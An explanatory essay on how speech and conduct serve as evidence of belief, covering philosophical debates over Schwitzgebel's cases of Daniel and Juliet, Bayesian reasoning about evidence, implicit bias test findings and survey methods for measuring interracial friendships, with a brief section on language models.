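# What conduct and speech show about belief, in people and in language models

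## Belief, and what can count as evidence of it

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People cannot look into one another's minds, so they infer what others believe from what those others say and do, but speech and conduct sometimes conflict. A man may say that his neighbour's dog is harmless and still cross the road whenever he meets it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long argued over what to conclude in such cases. Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, now raise a similar difficulty because they can answer a direct question one way and then produce something that conflicts with that answer while doing a task.

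### Belief, degree of belief and disposition

In ordinary English, "I believe" often signals firm, faith-like conviction. It can also signal that the speaker is unsure, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe in *Belief* (2025), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science. Philosophers use the word without either implication. In their sense, a student who is certain that class starts at two believes that it does. A belief also lasts while the person is thinking about other things. Harry, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believes that plaid ties are hideous even though he rarely thinks about it. Philosophers disagree about what more belief requires, such as a stored record in the mind or a readiness to act.

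A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances. Something can have a disposition without currently showing it, as salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Beliefs usually come with several dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, gives the example of the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to say "yes" when a guest asks if there is any, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty. Philosophers who disagree about whether such tendencies are the belief itself or only outward signs of it can still agree to treat them as evidence of belief.

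People also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. A mother may think it a fair guess that a historical rumour is true, assume that her son is at school, and be almost certain that she is eating a tomato. A degree of belief expresses this confidence as a number, from 0 for complete certainty that something is false to 1 for complete certainty that it is true. Bets are a common way to measure it. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut, her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75, and she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is shut. A high degree of belief may not amount to plain belief. Some philosophers hold that the owner of one lottery ticket can put her chance of losing at 0.9999 without quite believing that she will lose, because she treats the draw as an open question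 until it happens.

Evidence of what a person believes is either a verbal report or conduct. A verbal report is what a person says when asked what is true or what they believe. Conduct is everything else they do, including what they choose, what they avoid, what they give away, who they spend time with and how they react before they have time to think.

### Where the evidence comes from

People draw on both parts constantly, usually without much thought. In *Theory of mind on demand*, Roth and Marsella (2026) asked 40 people in the United Kingdom for examples of the beliefs, habits, opinions and goals of their mother, their best friend, a bus driver, the police and others, and then asked how they knew. The explanations were short, averaging about seven or eight words. One participant wrote that a friend believed in green issues "because she campaigns for this". Another was sure their mother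 thought tattoos were ugly because she did not want any. When participants had seen nothing of the person, they reasoned from the person's role instead, for example that a bus driver must think the public is rude because he meets rude passengers every day. Roth and Marsella recorded how people reason but did not ask the friends and mothers whether the answers were right.

Friends are one source of evidence. If a woman says she has nothing against people of another faith, the guest list at her wedding is some evidence of whether that is true, though it also depends on who lived in the town where she grew up. Choices are another source, especially when they involve some sacrifice. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a café although the office has a free coffee machine. She presumably cares about coffee,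 and she must also think the café's is better, so an observer can learn something about both her wants and her beliefs from the walk. Avoidance can also reflect either wants or beliefs. The man who avoids the dog may expect a bite, or he may just dislike muddy paws on his trousers. A monthly payment to a famine charity suggests that the giver thinks the money does some good, but it may also suggest that he likes his friends to know he gives.

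Spontaneous reactions can help separate what a person believes from what they want. According to *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a pleased or displeased face is a sign of whether an outcome suited a person's desires, while a surprised face is a sign that the outcome was unexpected given what the person believed. Surprise at an empty fridge is therefore fairly direct evidence that the person believed there was beer in it, whether or not they were thirsty. Psychologists apply this idea in laboratory tests that time how quickly people sort words and faces into categories, but it remains controversial whether those tests measure beliefs or only associations absorbed from the surrounding culture.

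Speech is the most direct evidence of belief and the easiest to fake. House buyers feign indifference to get a better price, and experienced sellers learn to ignore it. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. But for many beliefs there is little other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who never travels and believes there is at least one church in Nice. Nothing he does is likely to reveal this belief, so the way to find out is to ask him.

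### Why conduct never shows belief alone

Conduct is also imperfect evidence of belief, because it always depends on what a person wants as well as on what he thinks. The standard example comes from an objection usually credited to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, writing in 1957. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also believes the umbrella will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. If either of those conditions changes, the same belief about the weather leads to different behaviour.

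Suppose that for a walker, getting wet is as bad as losing 10 dollars, and carrying an umbrella all day is as bad as losing 2. Let p be his degree of belief that it will rain. If he leaves the umbrella at home, his expected loss is 10 × p, since he gets wet only if it rains. If he takes it, his loss is 2 whatever the weather. He should therefore take the umbrella when 10 × p is more than 2, that is, when p is above 0.2. If he is wearing a new suit and getting wet is as bad as losing 20 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.1.

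Two people who both put the chance of rain at 0.15 can act differently because one is wearing a suit and the other an old coat. Two people who both carry umbrellas may disagree about the weather, one thinking rain unlikely and the other thinking it nearly certain. Someone who enjoys a soaking will leave the umbrella at home even under a black sky. If people weigh outcomes in this way, carrying an umbrella shows only that the chance of rain, multiplied by how much the owner would mind getting wet, is greater than how much they mind carrying it. Many different combinations of belief and preference would therefore lead someone to carry one.

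Economists meet the same problem with real money. In the ultimatum game one player, the proposer, offers another a share of a fixed sum. If the second player accepts, they divide it as proposed; if he refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked out what six imaginary proposers would do, combining two sets of wants with three sets of beliefs about how the other player would respond. With 12 dollars to divide, his formulas give these offers:

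| What the proposer believes about acceptance | Wants only his own money | Cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from one half to certainty as the offer goes from nothing to half the sum | $3 | $6 |
| Chance rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from nothing to half the sum | $6 | $6 |
| Chance rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from nothing to the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

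Four of the six proposers make the even offer, including the selfish proposer in the middle row. By the formula for his beliefs, an offer of $4 has a one-in-two chance of being accepted, so he would keep $4 on average (half of $8). An offer of $6 is sure to be accepted and leaves him $6, and offering more would only give money away. He therefore splits the sum evenly out of pure self-interest, and an observer who sees the even split cannot tell him from a generous man.

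A wrong assumption about what people believe can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want. Manski gives the example of young people deciding whether to go to college. A researcher who wrongly assumes that they consider their own ability when estimating what college would earn them may conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings. Manski proposes asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with the record of their choices. He is thus arguing for the use of verbal reports in economics, the discipline that has relied most heavily on choices.

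Bets and experiments can also narrow the gap. A bet is a convenient measure of belief because the stake is visible, although a person who hates risk will offer less than 75 cents for the restaurant ticket even if they are just as confident that the restaurant is open. Experimenters can try to change what people believe without changing what they want. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a design from placebo research in which some smokers get ordinary cigarettes and others get cigarettes without nicotine. The researchers tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. If the four groups are otherwise alike, comparing them separates the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. In one such study, from 2015, believing that the cigarette contained nicotine had a larger effect on cravings than the nicotine did.

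Outside the laboratory, people seem to instinctively take some account of how difficult an action is. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies suggesting that children and adults infer what others believe and want by assuming that people weigh the difficulty of an action against its rewards. Difficulty matters even for the simple question of whether someone already knows something. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* that people who don't know something often don't bother to find out if doing so is hard, and people who know it often check anyway when checking is easy.

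### How much a piece of evidence is worth

None of this makes conduct worthless as evidence. It means that an observer has to ask how likely the conduct would be if the person held the belief, and how likely it would be if he did not. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that first appeared in 1764, turns the two answers into a measure of strength. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, it comes to this:

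odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability of the hypothesis.

In this example with invented numbers, an observer wants to know whether a woman believes that people with enough to live on have a duty to give to the poor. The observer starts by giving a 50% chance that she does, and may then learn one of four things.

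| What the observer learns | Probability if she believes it | Probability if she does not | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says yes when asked | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| She says no when asked | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 11% |
| She gives a tenth of her income | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 91% |
| She does not give a tenth | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |

Suppose 1,000 people believe in the duty to give and 1,000 do not. Asked whether they believe in it, 950 of the believers say yes, and so do 600 of the others, because yes is the agreeable answer and commits them to nothing. Believers are therefore 950 of the 1,550 who say yes, or 61%. Only 100 believers and 10 of the others give a tenth of their income, so believers are 100 of the 110 givers, or 91%. Among those who do not give, 900 are believers and 990 are not, so believers make up 48%, close to their half of the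 whole group.

A demanding act can thus be strong evidence for a belief while its absence is weak evidence against it. Most believers in the example find a tenth too much to give, so not giving it hardly distinguishes them from nonbelievers. The reverse holds for the easy answer, where a yes is weak evidence for the belief but a no is fairly strong evidence against it. On these numbers, an observer who learns that the woman says yes and does not give should put the probability that she believes in the duty at about 59%, slightly higher than before, even though she looks like a hypocrite. (This assumes that, within each group, those who say yes are as likely to give as the rest.) Absence is stronger evidence when nearly every believer would perform the act. For example, someone who stays at the kitchen table while the smoke alarm rings probably does not believe that the house is on fire.

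Wants and costs affect the two probabilities. If the woman belongs to a congregation where members notice who gives, more people without the belief will also give a tenth. If their share rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the believers' share stays the same, the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the gift raises the observer's probability only to 67%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original figures, an observer who began at 5% would reach about 34% on learning of the gift, a large increase but still less than an even chance.

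The arithmetic is sound, but the probabilities it requires are hard to obtain. A doctor can find out how often a test is wrong by trying it on patients already known to have the illness. Nobody has a comparable group of people known to believe in a duty, because how to tell who believes in it is the question at issue. Observers therefore have to estimate the probabilities, and two who estimate them differently will draw different conclusions from the same gift.

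### Language models

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, piece by piece, with what is likely to come next. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to continue. A prompt affects only the conversation it belongs to, while fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can change the model's output in every later conversation. A model's verbal reports and conduct both usually take the form of text. For example, "the chance of rain is 15%" is a report, and a command that books the outdoor venue is conduct. Either can change with the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that what a model appears to believe depends far more on context than the beliefs of people or animals do, and that models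 readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, in a detail they can seldom achieve with people. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from those numbers, such as whether the sentence just processed is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need further experiments to show that the model's answers depend on it. Whether any of this amounts to belief is disputed, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) addresses only the narrower question of whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its outputs.

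## A man who praises low-paid workers but does not treat them as equals

An observer could work out more of what the walker believed about the rain by learning how much he minded getting wet. But sometimes an observer could know everything a person says, does and feels and still be unsure what that person believes. Schwitzgebel (2017) describes an invented example, a man named Daniel, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*.

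### Daniel and Juliet

Daniel, a thirty-year-old graduate student in philosophy, votes for liberal Democrats and makes a point of tipping well. He argues passionately with his right-leaning uncle that farm labourers, hotel staff and cleaners deserve at least as much respect as lawyers, engineers and professors, and he feels no doubt about it. He also tries to be especially nice to low-paid workers, but it does not come naturally to him. He corners someone clearing tables at a diner and announces that the job is "just as valuable as writing philosophy". He means it in a way, but it sounds false to both of them.

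Daniel is respectful towards doctors, engineers and managers without trying. He listens to them more closely, steps aside for them in the hallway and cares more about their approval. If a migrant labourer has a roomy exit-row seat on a plane while an engineer is squeezed into a middle seat, Daniel briefly feels that something is wrong. In a department store, he hardly notices when a well-dressed man interrupts an employee who is talking to a poorly dressed customer, but he would think the poorly dressed customer rude for doing the same. He occasionally connects with a poor person, and may feel a little proud of himself afterwards.

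Daniel is not lying. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, contrasts people like him with a corrupt politician who campaigns against bribery. The politician believes in taking bribes, so his behavior, including his lying, fits his belief. Daniel also doesn't change his mind from day to day. He can show class prejudice in his tone while lecturing a housekeeper on its evils, and he at least suspects that he does this.

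Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) introduced Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing and defends it in argument. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this and try to compensate, sometimes by reading black students' comments generously, which can become condescending.

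### The case for taking them at their word

The simplest answer is that Daniel believes what he says. Intellectualism is the view that sincere, reflective endorsement of a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. The disquotational principle, which the philosopher Saul Kripke stated in 1979, leads to this view. Under this principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection believes what the sentence says. Kripke called it disquotational because it lets a listener remove the quotation marks. Daniel speaks English and, after reflection, sincerely assents to "the working poor deserve equal respect", so by this principle he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, regardless of how he acts.

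L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter, whether or not one is willing to act or reason accordingly. Matthew Boyle holds that a rational person's belief consists in his continuing assent.

Intellectualism also fits the common idea that people have special authority about their own beliefs. A student who wonders whether she believes that class starts at two usually thinks about the timetable, not about herself. Alex Byrne argues that if she reaches an answer this way and then says she believes it, she must be right about her own belief. If believing also required the right conduct, Daniel would have to ask the staff at the diner how he treats them before he could say what he believes about respect.

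Another argument is that Daniel is fighting habits he disowns. Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs a different route, but he drives to the bridge anyway on each of the next two mornings. It would be odd to send him proof that the bridge is closed, since he already knew. Aaron Zimmerman argues that such mistakes come from habit rather than from a false belief, using the similar example of a man who takes rubbish to where the bin used to be. Daniel's deference may be a similar habit. His efforts at kindness support this reading, since he would have little reason to correct himself if he sincerely thought cleaners deserved less respect.

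Tamar Gendler argues that beliefs change at once when the evidence changes and that reactions like Juliet's do not, so she separates the two and calls the reactions aliefs. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that conduct sometimes responds to evidence better than speech does. A baseball fielder sees the ball leave the bat and runs to the right spot, but he cannot say where it will land. In a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game were less accurate than experts who did not. Schwitzgebel points out that when he starts using a new car park, he soon walks there without thinking. He also suspects that Juliet's belief in equality is so closely tied to her politics that she would be slow to give it up if the evidence went against it.

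These examples answer Gendler well, because they show that people's reactions can respond to evidence, as their speech does. They are a weaker objection to the argument from disowned habits, which depends on which of his tendencies Daniel endorses. He would endorse his egalitarian speech even if his reactions were better informed.

### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel himself argued in 2010 that Juliet neither simply believes in racial equality nor simply fails to. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. In Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate warily, shudder, and warn other skaters. A person can have only some of these dispositions, and some gaps do not count against the belief. A skater who says nothing because he would enjoy seeing the others fall in still believes that the ice is thin. But Juliet has no such excuse, and she has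 gaps throughout her feelings, her expectations, and her judgments of particular people.

Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to a computer that works well except just after printing, when it crashes. He would tell a son who wants to play games on a plane that the computer is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it is not. The accurate answer is that it crashes just after printing. In the same way, someone organising a debate can say that Juliet believes in racial equality, and a black student advising a friend about Juliet's class can fairly say that she does not.

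An in-between belief is different from a degree of belief of 0.5, which means being unsure. Juliet is sure when the question comes up, but at other times she reacts as if the opposite were true. A single degree of belief can't describe both her certainty and her reactions.

Other philosophers describe such cases more simply. David Hunter holds that people like Juliet have the racist belief and disown it, much as a smoker may disown his craving. Schwitzgebel says he would lean towards this answer if he had to choose between the two plain ones, because it better captures how she treats people from day to day. But it leaves out how she reasons and which side she would take in an argument. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that confidence in such cases varies with the situation. This does not explain how Juliet can undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.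 It also does not settle what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else.

Tumulty defends the in-between answer with an example. Frances knows that her close friend Harry was born on 13 April and that he likes people to remember it, but she is overworked and forgets to call him that day. If Frances believed it was his birthday, then those who want a definite answer have to find some other mental state that kept her from acting, such as a feeling that Harry is unimportant. If she did not believe it, she is too much like a new colleague who never knew the date. Tumulty thinks it better to say only that she fell short of fully believing it. Juliet may likewise fall short of believing in equality without believing in inequality, just as someone who fails to carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing another song.

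The comparison with forgetting suits Frances better than Juliet. Forgetting explains why something does not happen, but Juliet underrates black students and not white ones. Merely falling short of egalitarian belief would not produce that pattern. Tumulty allows that some mismatches need a further mental state to explain them, and Juliet's seems to be one of them.

### Why the word might belong to conduct

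In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel set his earlier arguments aside and made a practical case for pragmatism about belief, the view that fully believing something requires acting and reacting as though it were true, not just endorsing it. He describes the argument as a trunk with three branches. The trunk is that philosophers use "belief" to explain action, knowledge, religion and much else, and that a word this important should name the most important thing it reasonably could. He thinks how a person generally lives is more important than what he endorses on reflection. He suggests calling the endorsement "judgment". In these terms, Daniel judges that the working poor deserve equal respect but does not fully believe it.

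The trunk argument only sets a default, and the branch arguments are meant to support it. One branch, about values, is that calling Daniel a believer groups him with people who live by the claim and so treats the difference between him and them as secondary. Schwitzgebel does not want to excuse Daniel, or himself, that easily. This will persuade people who already rank conduct above considered opinion, but an intellectualist, who ranks considered opinion higher, has no reason to accept either the branch or the trunk.

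Schwitzgebel also argues that most philosophers who made belief a central topic wanted to explain thought and action generally, and that tying the word "belief" to endorsement would narrow their subject. He imagines explaining to a cousin who is a firefighter that philosophers care whether people act on what they say. His last argument is that intellectualism makes it too easy to think well of oneself. If Daniel can find out what he believes by asking himself what he would endorse, he will always get a flattering answer. Pragmatism requires him to look at how he treats the person clearing his table.

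That last point is a prediction about how people would behave, and it could be wrong. Daniel might find his rudeness less troubling once he learned that it did not conflict with anything he fully believed. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would react this way. He also says that a person's reactions are sometimes wiser than her opinions. Nancy, for example, insists that her underachieving son will soon be a star salesman but mostly acts as though he won't. Gendler would instead use "belief" for what a person endorses and give the automatic reactions their own name. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that it would do less to change what philosophers pay attention to.

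### Speaking for someone and predicting them

People say what someone else believes to report what that person would say, or to predict or explain what that person does. Usually one statement serves both purposes. Someone who says "She believes that class starts at two" is reporting what she would say if asked and also predicting when she will turn up.

Daniel praises low-paid workers but does not treat them as equals. If a friend asks him whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, he should say yes, because "kind of" would suggest doubts that he does not have. But his grandmother can scold him by asking whether he really believes it, and two custodians who gossip that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect also have a point. Schwitzgebel imagines Daniel at sixty, after years of insecure teaching jobs and bar work under bad bosses, saying that he did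 not believe it deep down at thirty but does now.

Ordinary speech supports both sides. Schwitzgebel accepts that his proposal has a drawback, since Daniel's "I believe" would have to count as a report of his judgment. In comments on his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), he also allows for weakness of will. A person who rarely does something can count as believing that she ought to do it if she feels guilty, plans against temptation and asks friends to help her, but not if she merely says that she ought to.

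Several philosophers, including Gendler and Zimmerman, have told Schwitzgebel that his view may be too harsh. They suggest that Daniel might get angry, and that it might do more good to say that of course he believes in equal respect and then point out his reactions that conflict with that belief. Schwitzgebel replies that studies of how best to confront prejudice have mixed results. He adds that he does not flatly deny that Daniel believes what he says. He also says that Daniel's condition is normal and writes, "I see a lot of myself in him."

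Tumulty's work suggests a way to be gentle without giving up the in-between view. People often describe others partly to encourage them, as when a friend tells a smoker who is looking for a cigarette, "You really want to quit." If attitudes can be in between, such a remark need not be false, and hearing it may help make it true. Daniel's friends could likewise encourage him by telling him that he believes in equal respect.

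### Beliefs as stored representations

For Schwitzgebel, a full list of Daniel's dispositions leaves nothing more to find out about what he believes. Representationalists disagree, because they think a belief is a stored mental representation, often something like a sentence, which speech and conduct may each reveal imperfectly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that people store their beliefs in separate fragments that can contradict one another. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. On this account, Juliet has stored both an egalitarian belief, which she uses when she plans and speaks, and a racist one, which guides her quick reactions.

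Schwitzgebel objects that once someone has described when Juliet acts in each way, saying that she believes both things adds only confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it adds an explanation, and they point to psychological findings that they think dispositions cannot explain:

- People sort a pack of cards faster and more accurately when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The cards are the same, so the difference seems to lie in how people represent the task. The slower version contains negations.
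- In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people spent time turning knobs and then, at the experimenters' request, told others that the task was fun. Those who received $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. People who had lied for $1 could not easily square that with thinking themselves decent, so they came to believe that the task had been fun.
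- After reading "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", people responded faster to an 8 when a 3 had flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Flashing the 8 did not speed up the 3. This is what one would expect if the mind applies a rule of logic to a stored sentence, and a simple association between the numbers would be more likely to work in both directions.

The findings are good evidence that minds contain structured representations. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because his theory leaves open what mechanism produces the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if representations explain the dispositions, then the representations are the beliefs. Schwitzgebel counters that a representation counts as a belief only if it is connected to the rest of a person's thinking. The early stages of vision contain representations that nobody would call beliefs. If each of Juliet's stored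 sentences guides only part of what she does, both may be in-between cases of belief.

The two sides also disagree about how many beliefs a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, challenges representationalists to say which of these beliefs the mind actually stores. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could show which, because people should take longer to judge a claim they have to infer than one they have stored. Schwitzgebel wrote in a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), that he would give up his view if cognitive scientists identified the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

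### A preference instead of a hidden belief

In *The Limits of the Doxastic* ("doxastic" means "related to belief"), Crane and Farkas (2022) doubt that a mismatch between what people say and what they do must come from a second, hidden belief. Suppose Juliet invites only white students to special meetings after class. She may do this simply because she finds them more appealing. That preference is objectionable and leads to unjust treatment, but she could have it while fully believing that the races are equally intelligent.

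Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, think there may be no fact about whether Juliet is biased by her likes or in two minds about intelligence, and they do not insist that preference is the right explanation. They see the unconscious mind as a mass of dispositions that does not divide neatly into beliefs and desires. On their view, a person who says what she believes is giving a simplified model of that mass, as a scientist might model a complicated system. They compare beliefs with character traits, which are also useful for explaining people even though they don't match anything as neat inside them.

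Preference explains the meetings well, but it does not easily explain why a good comment surprises Juliet more when it comes from a black student. Her surprise suggests that she expected less. Daniel may want the approval of engineers because he is ambitious, but his feeling that the poorly dressed customer is rude is also harder to explain as a preference. It is a judgment about how people ought to treat one another. Both Juliet and Daniel seem to have something close to a belief as well as likes and dislikes.

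### Facts and words

Gendler, Hunter and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything Daniel said, did and felt, and still disagree about whether he believed in equal respect. That disagreement would be about how to use the word "believe". Schwitzgebel says that his dispute with those who judge Daniel's belief by what Daniel says is partly terminological. The dispute still matters, as arguments about what to call torture do.

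Other parts of the dispute are factual. Experiments may show whether people store contradictory beliefs in separate fragments, and whether blunt criticism changes people like Daniel more than gentle criticism does. For everyday purposes, it often helps to ask what the listener wants to know. If Daniel's uncle wants to know what Daniel will say at dinner, we can safely tell him that Daniel believes in equal respect. The same answer would mislead a new cleaner in Daniel's building who wants to know how Daniel will treat him.

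### How common people like Juliet are

Daniel and Juliet are invented examples, and only evidence can show how many people resemble them. The best-known tool for gathering it is the implicit association test, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe as a way to probe automatic responses such as reaction times. In the race version, a person uses two computer keys to sort faces and words as quickly as possible. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairings are reversed. Someone who is slower in the reversed round gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people. Most white Americans who take the test get such a score, including many who say they have no preference.

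Schwitzgebel expects that Juliet would too, but he adds that a score alone might not justify calling someone racist in the way that she is. How much it justifies depends partly on how well scores predict conduct. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Several teams have pooled the results of many studies:

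- Greenwald and colleagues, in a 2009 meta-analysis led by the test's inventor, found an average correlation of about 0.24 in studies of black and white Americans. People's own reports of their attitudes did worse, at about 0.12.
- Oswald and colleagues, in a 2013 meta-analysis that selected and combined studies differently, put the figure for race at about 0.15. They concluded that the test did no better than simple questionnaires.
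- Kurdi and colleagues, in a 2019 meta-analysis of 217 research reports with about 36,000 participants, estimated what each measure adds to the other. On a similar scale, the test contributed 0.14 and self-reports 0.11. Results varied widely between studies.

A correlation of 0.15 is small. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average scores will act with above-average bias, compared with 50% if the test were useless. A high score therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which makes it weaker evidence than the woman's easy "yes" when asked about giving to the poor. A correlation of 0.24 would raise the 55% to about 58%. Greenwald and two colleagues argued in 2015 that effects of this size can still matter across a society because they affect many people, or the same people repeatedly.

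The test therefore cannot show that a particular professor is like Juliet, or how many people are like her. Her bias appears in her grading, hiring and conversation over many years. A closer test would be to give professors who affirm racial equality the same essays under different students' names and compare the marks.

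## Friends: who people say they know and whom they name

Juliet's friends might be better evidence of what she believes than her lectures. People make friends over years, mostly when nobody is testing them, and keeping a friend takes more effort than stating an opinion. But researchers can seldom watch friendships form, so they usually have to ask people who their friends are, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

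### Three ways of asking

In 1998 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, included an experiment on friendships between black and white people. *Measuring Inter-racial Friendships* (Smith, 1999) describes how the survey split its 2,832 respondents at random into three groups. Interviewers asked one sixth of them directly whether any of the good friends they felt close to were black or, if the respondent was black, white. They asked a third whether they had any good friends they felt close to, then how many, and finally how many of those were black or white. The remaining half gave the first names of their good friends, other than a husband or wife. The interviewer wrote down up to five names and, once the list was complete, asked about each friend's religion and race.

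| How the interviewer asked | White people reporting a black friend | Black people reporting a white friend |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 42% | 62% |
| Number of friends first, then how many were of the other race | 24% | 45% |
| Names first, then each friend's race | 6% | 15% |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the differences almost certainly come from the questions and not from the people. White respondents were seven times as likely to report a black friend when asked directly as when asked for names first.

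Someone asked directly whether he has a friend of a particular race searches his memory for a person who might count. People can use the word "friend" loosely. In a 1976 poll, 44% of white Americans said there was a black person they could "really call a friend", but in a 1978 poll only 32% said there was one they could "really call a close friend". The respondent may also want to seem unprejudiced. Smith suggests that some people even infer that they must have friends in a group because they feel friendly towards it. When they answer "yes", they are reporting their attitude, which adds little to what they would have said if asked about it directly.

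It is harder for respondents to skew their answers when they name their friends before being asked about race. Someone who has already listed Anna, Joe and Maria can only say what race each of them is, which he almost always knows. Asking first for the number of friends probably falls in between, because people commit to a total before race comes up but can still overstate how many of those friends are of another race.

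Asking for names may instead miss real friends, since listing people is tiresome and the interviewer stopped writing at five. But Smith found that 67% of the people who gave a number had five good friends or fewer, so the limit would not have affected most of them. Black friends made up 2.0% of the people whom white respondents named first and 1.8% of those they named fifth. One would expect the share to rise if black friends were mostly more distant ones. Among people with five friends or fewer, the gap between counting and naming shrank only slightly. Casual contacts do not seem to be much more racially mixed either. Using the 2006 survey, DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues (2011), in *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust*, found that Americans saw their whole circle of acquaintances as about as segregated as their close ties. Smith thinks names probably give the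 most accurate figures, but says he cannot prove it.

More recent figures than those from 1998 come from *Mapping Americans' Core Friendship Networks* (PRRI, 2022). In March 2022 PRRI, an American polling organisation, asked 5,461 people online to name up to seven people with whom they had discussed important matters in the previous six months. In white Americans' networks, 90% of the people were white, and in black Americans' networks, 78% were black. The share of white Americans who named only white people fell from 75% in 2013 to 67% in 2022, while the share of black Americans who named only black people fell from 65% to 46%.

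These numbers cannot be compared with Smith's 6% to measure change since 1998, because about half of the people named in 2022 were close family, and a white person's network counts as mixed if it includes anyone who is not white. Even the change since 2013 is partly uncertain, because people named 4.2 contacts on average in 2022, up from 3.4 in 2013, and a longer list is more likely to include someone of another race. The white share of white people's networks barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so longer lists may explain much of the fall in all-white networks. Black Americans' networks changed more clearly, with the black share falling from 83% to 78%.

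### Who is there to befriend

An accurate list of someone's friends still depends on whom that person has met. In Smith's data, 60% of non-black people whose co-workers were half black said yes when asked directly about black friends, compared with 36% of those whose co-workers were all white. Among those strongly in favour of a relative marrying a black person, 58% said they had a close black friend, compared with 22% of those strongly opposed. The effects of workplace and attitude are hard to separate, because tolerant people may choose mixed workplaces, and working or making friends with black people may make someone more tolerant.

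The size of a group affects what share of its members have a friend in another group, even when everyone is equally willing. Smith imagines 12 black people and 88 white people with five friendships between the two groups, and nobody in more than one of them. Five of the 12 black people (42%) then have a white friend, but only five of the 88 white people (6%) have a black one. An observer who took these percentages as a measure of goodwill would think the white people much less friendly, although each group has five people in these friendships.

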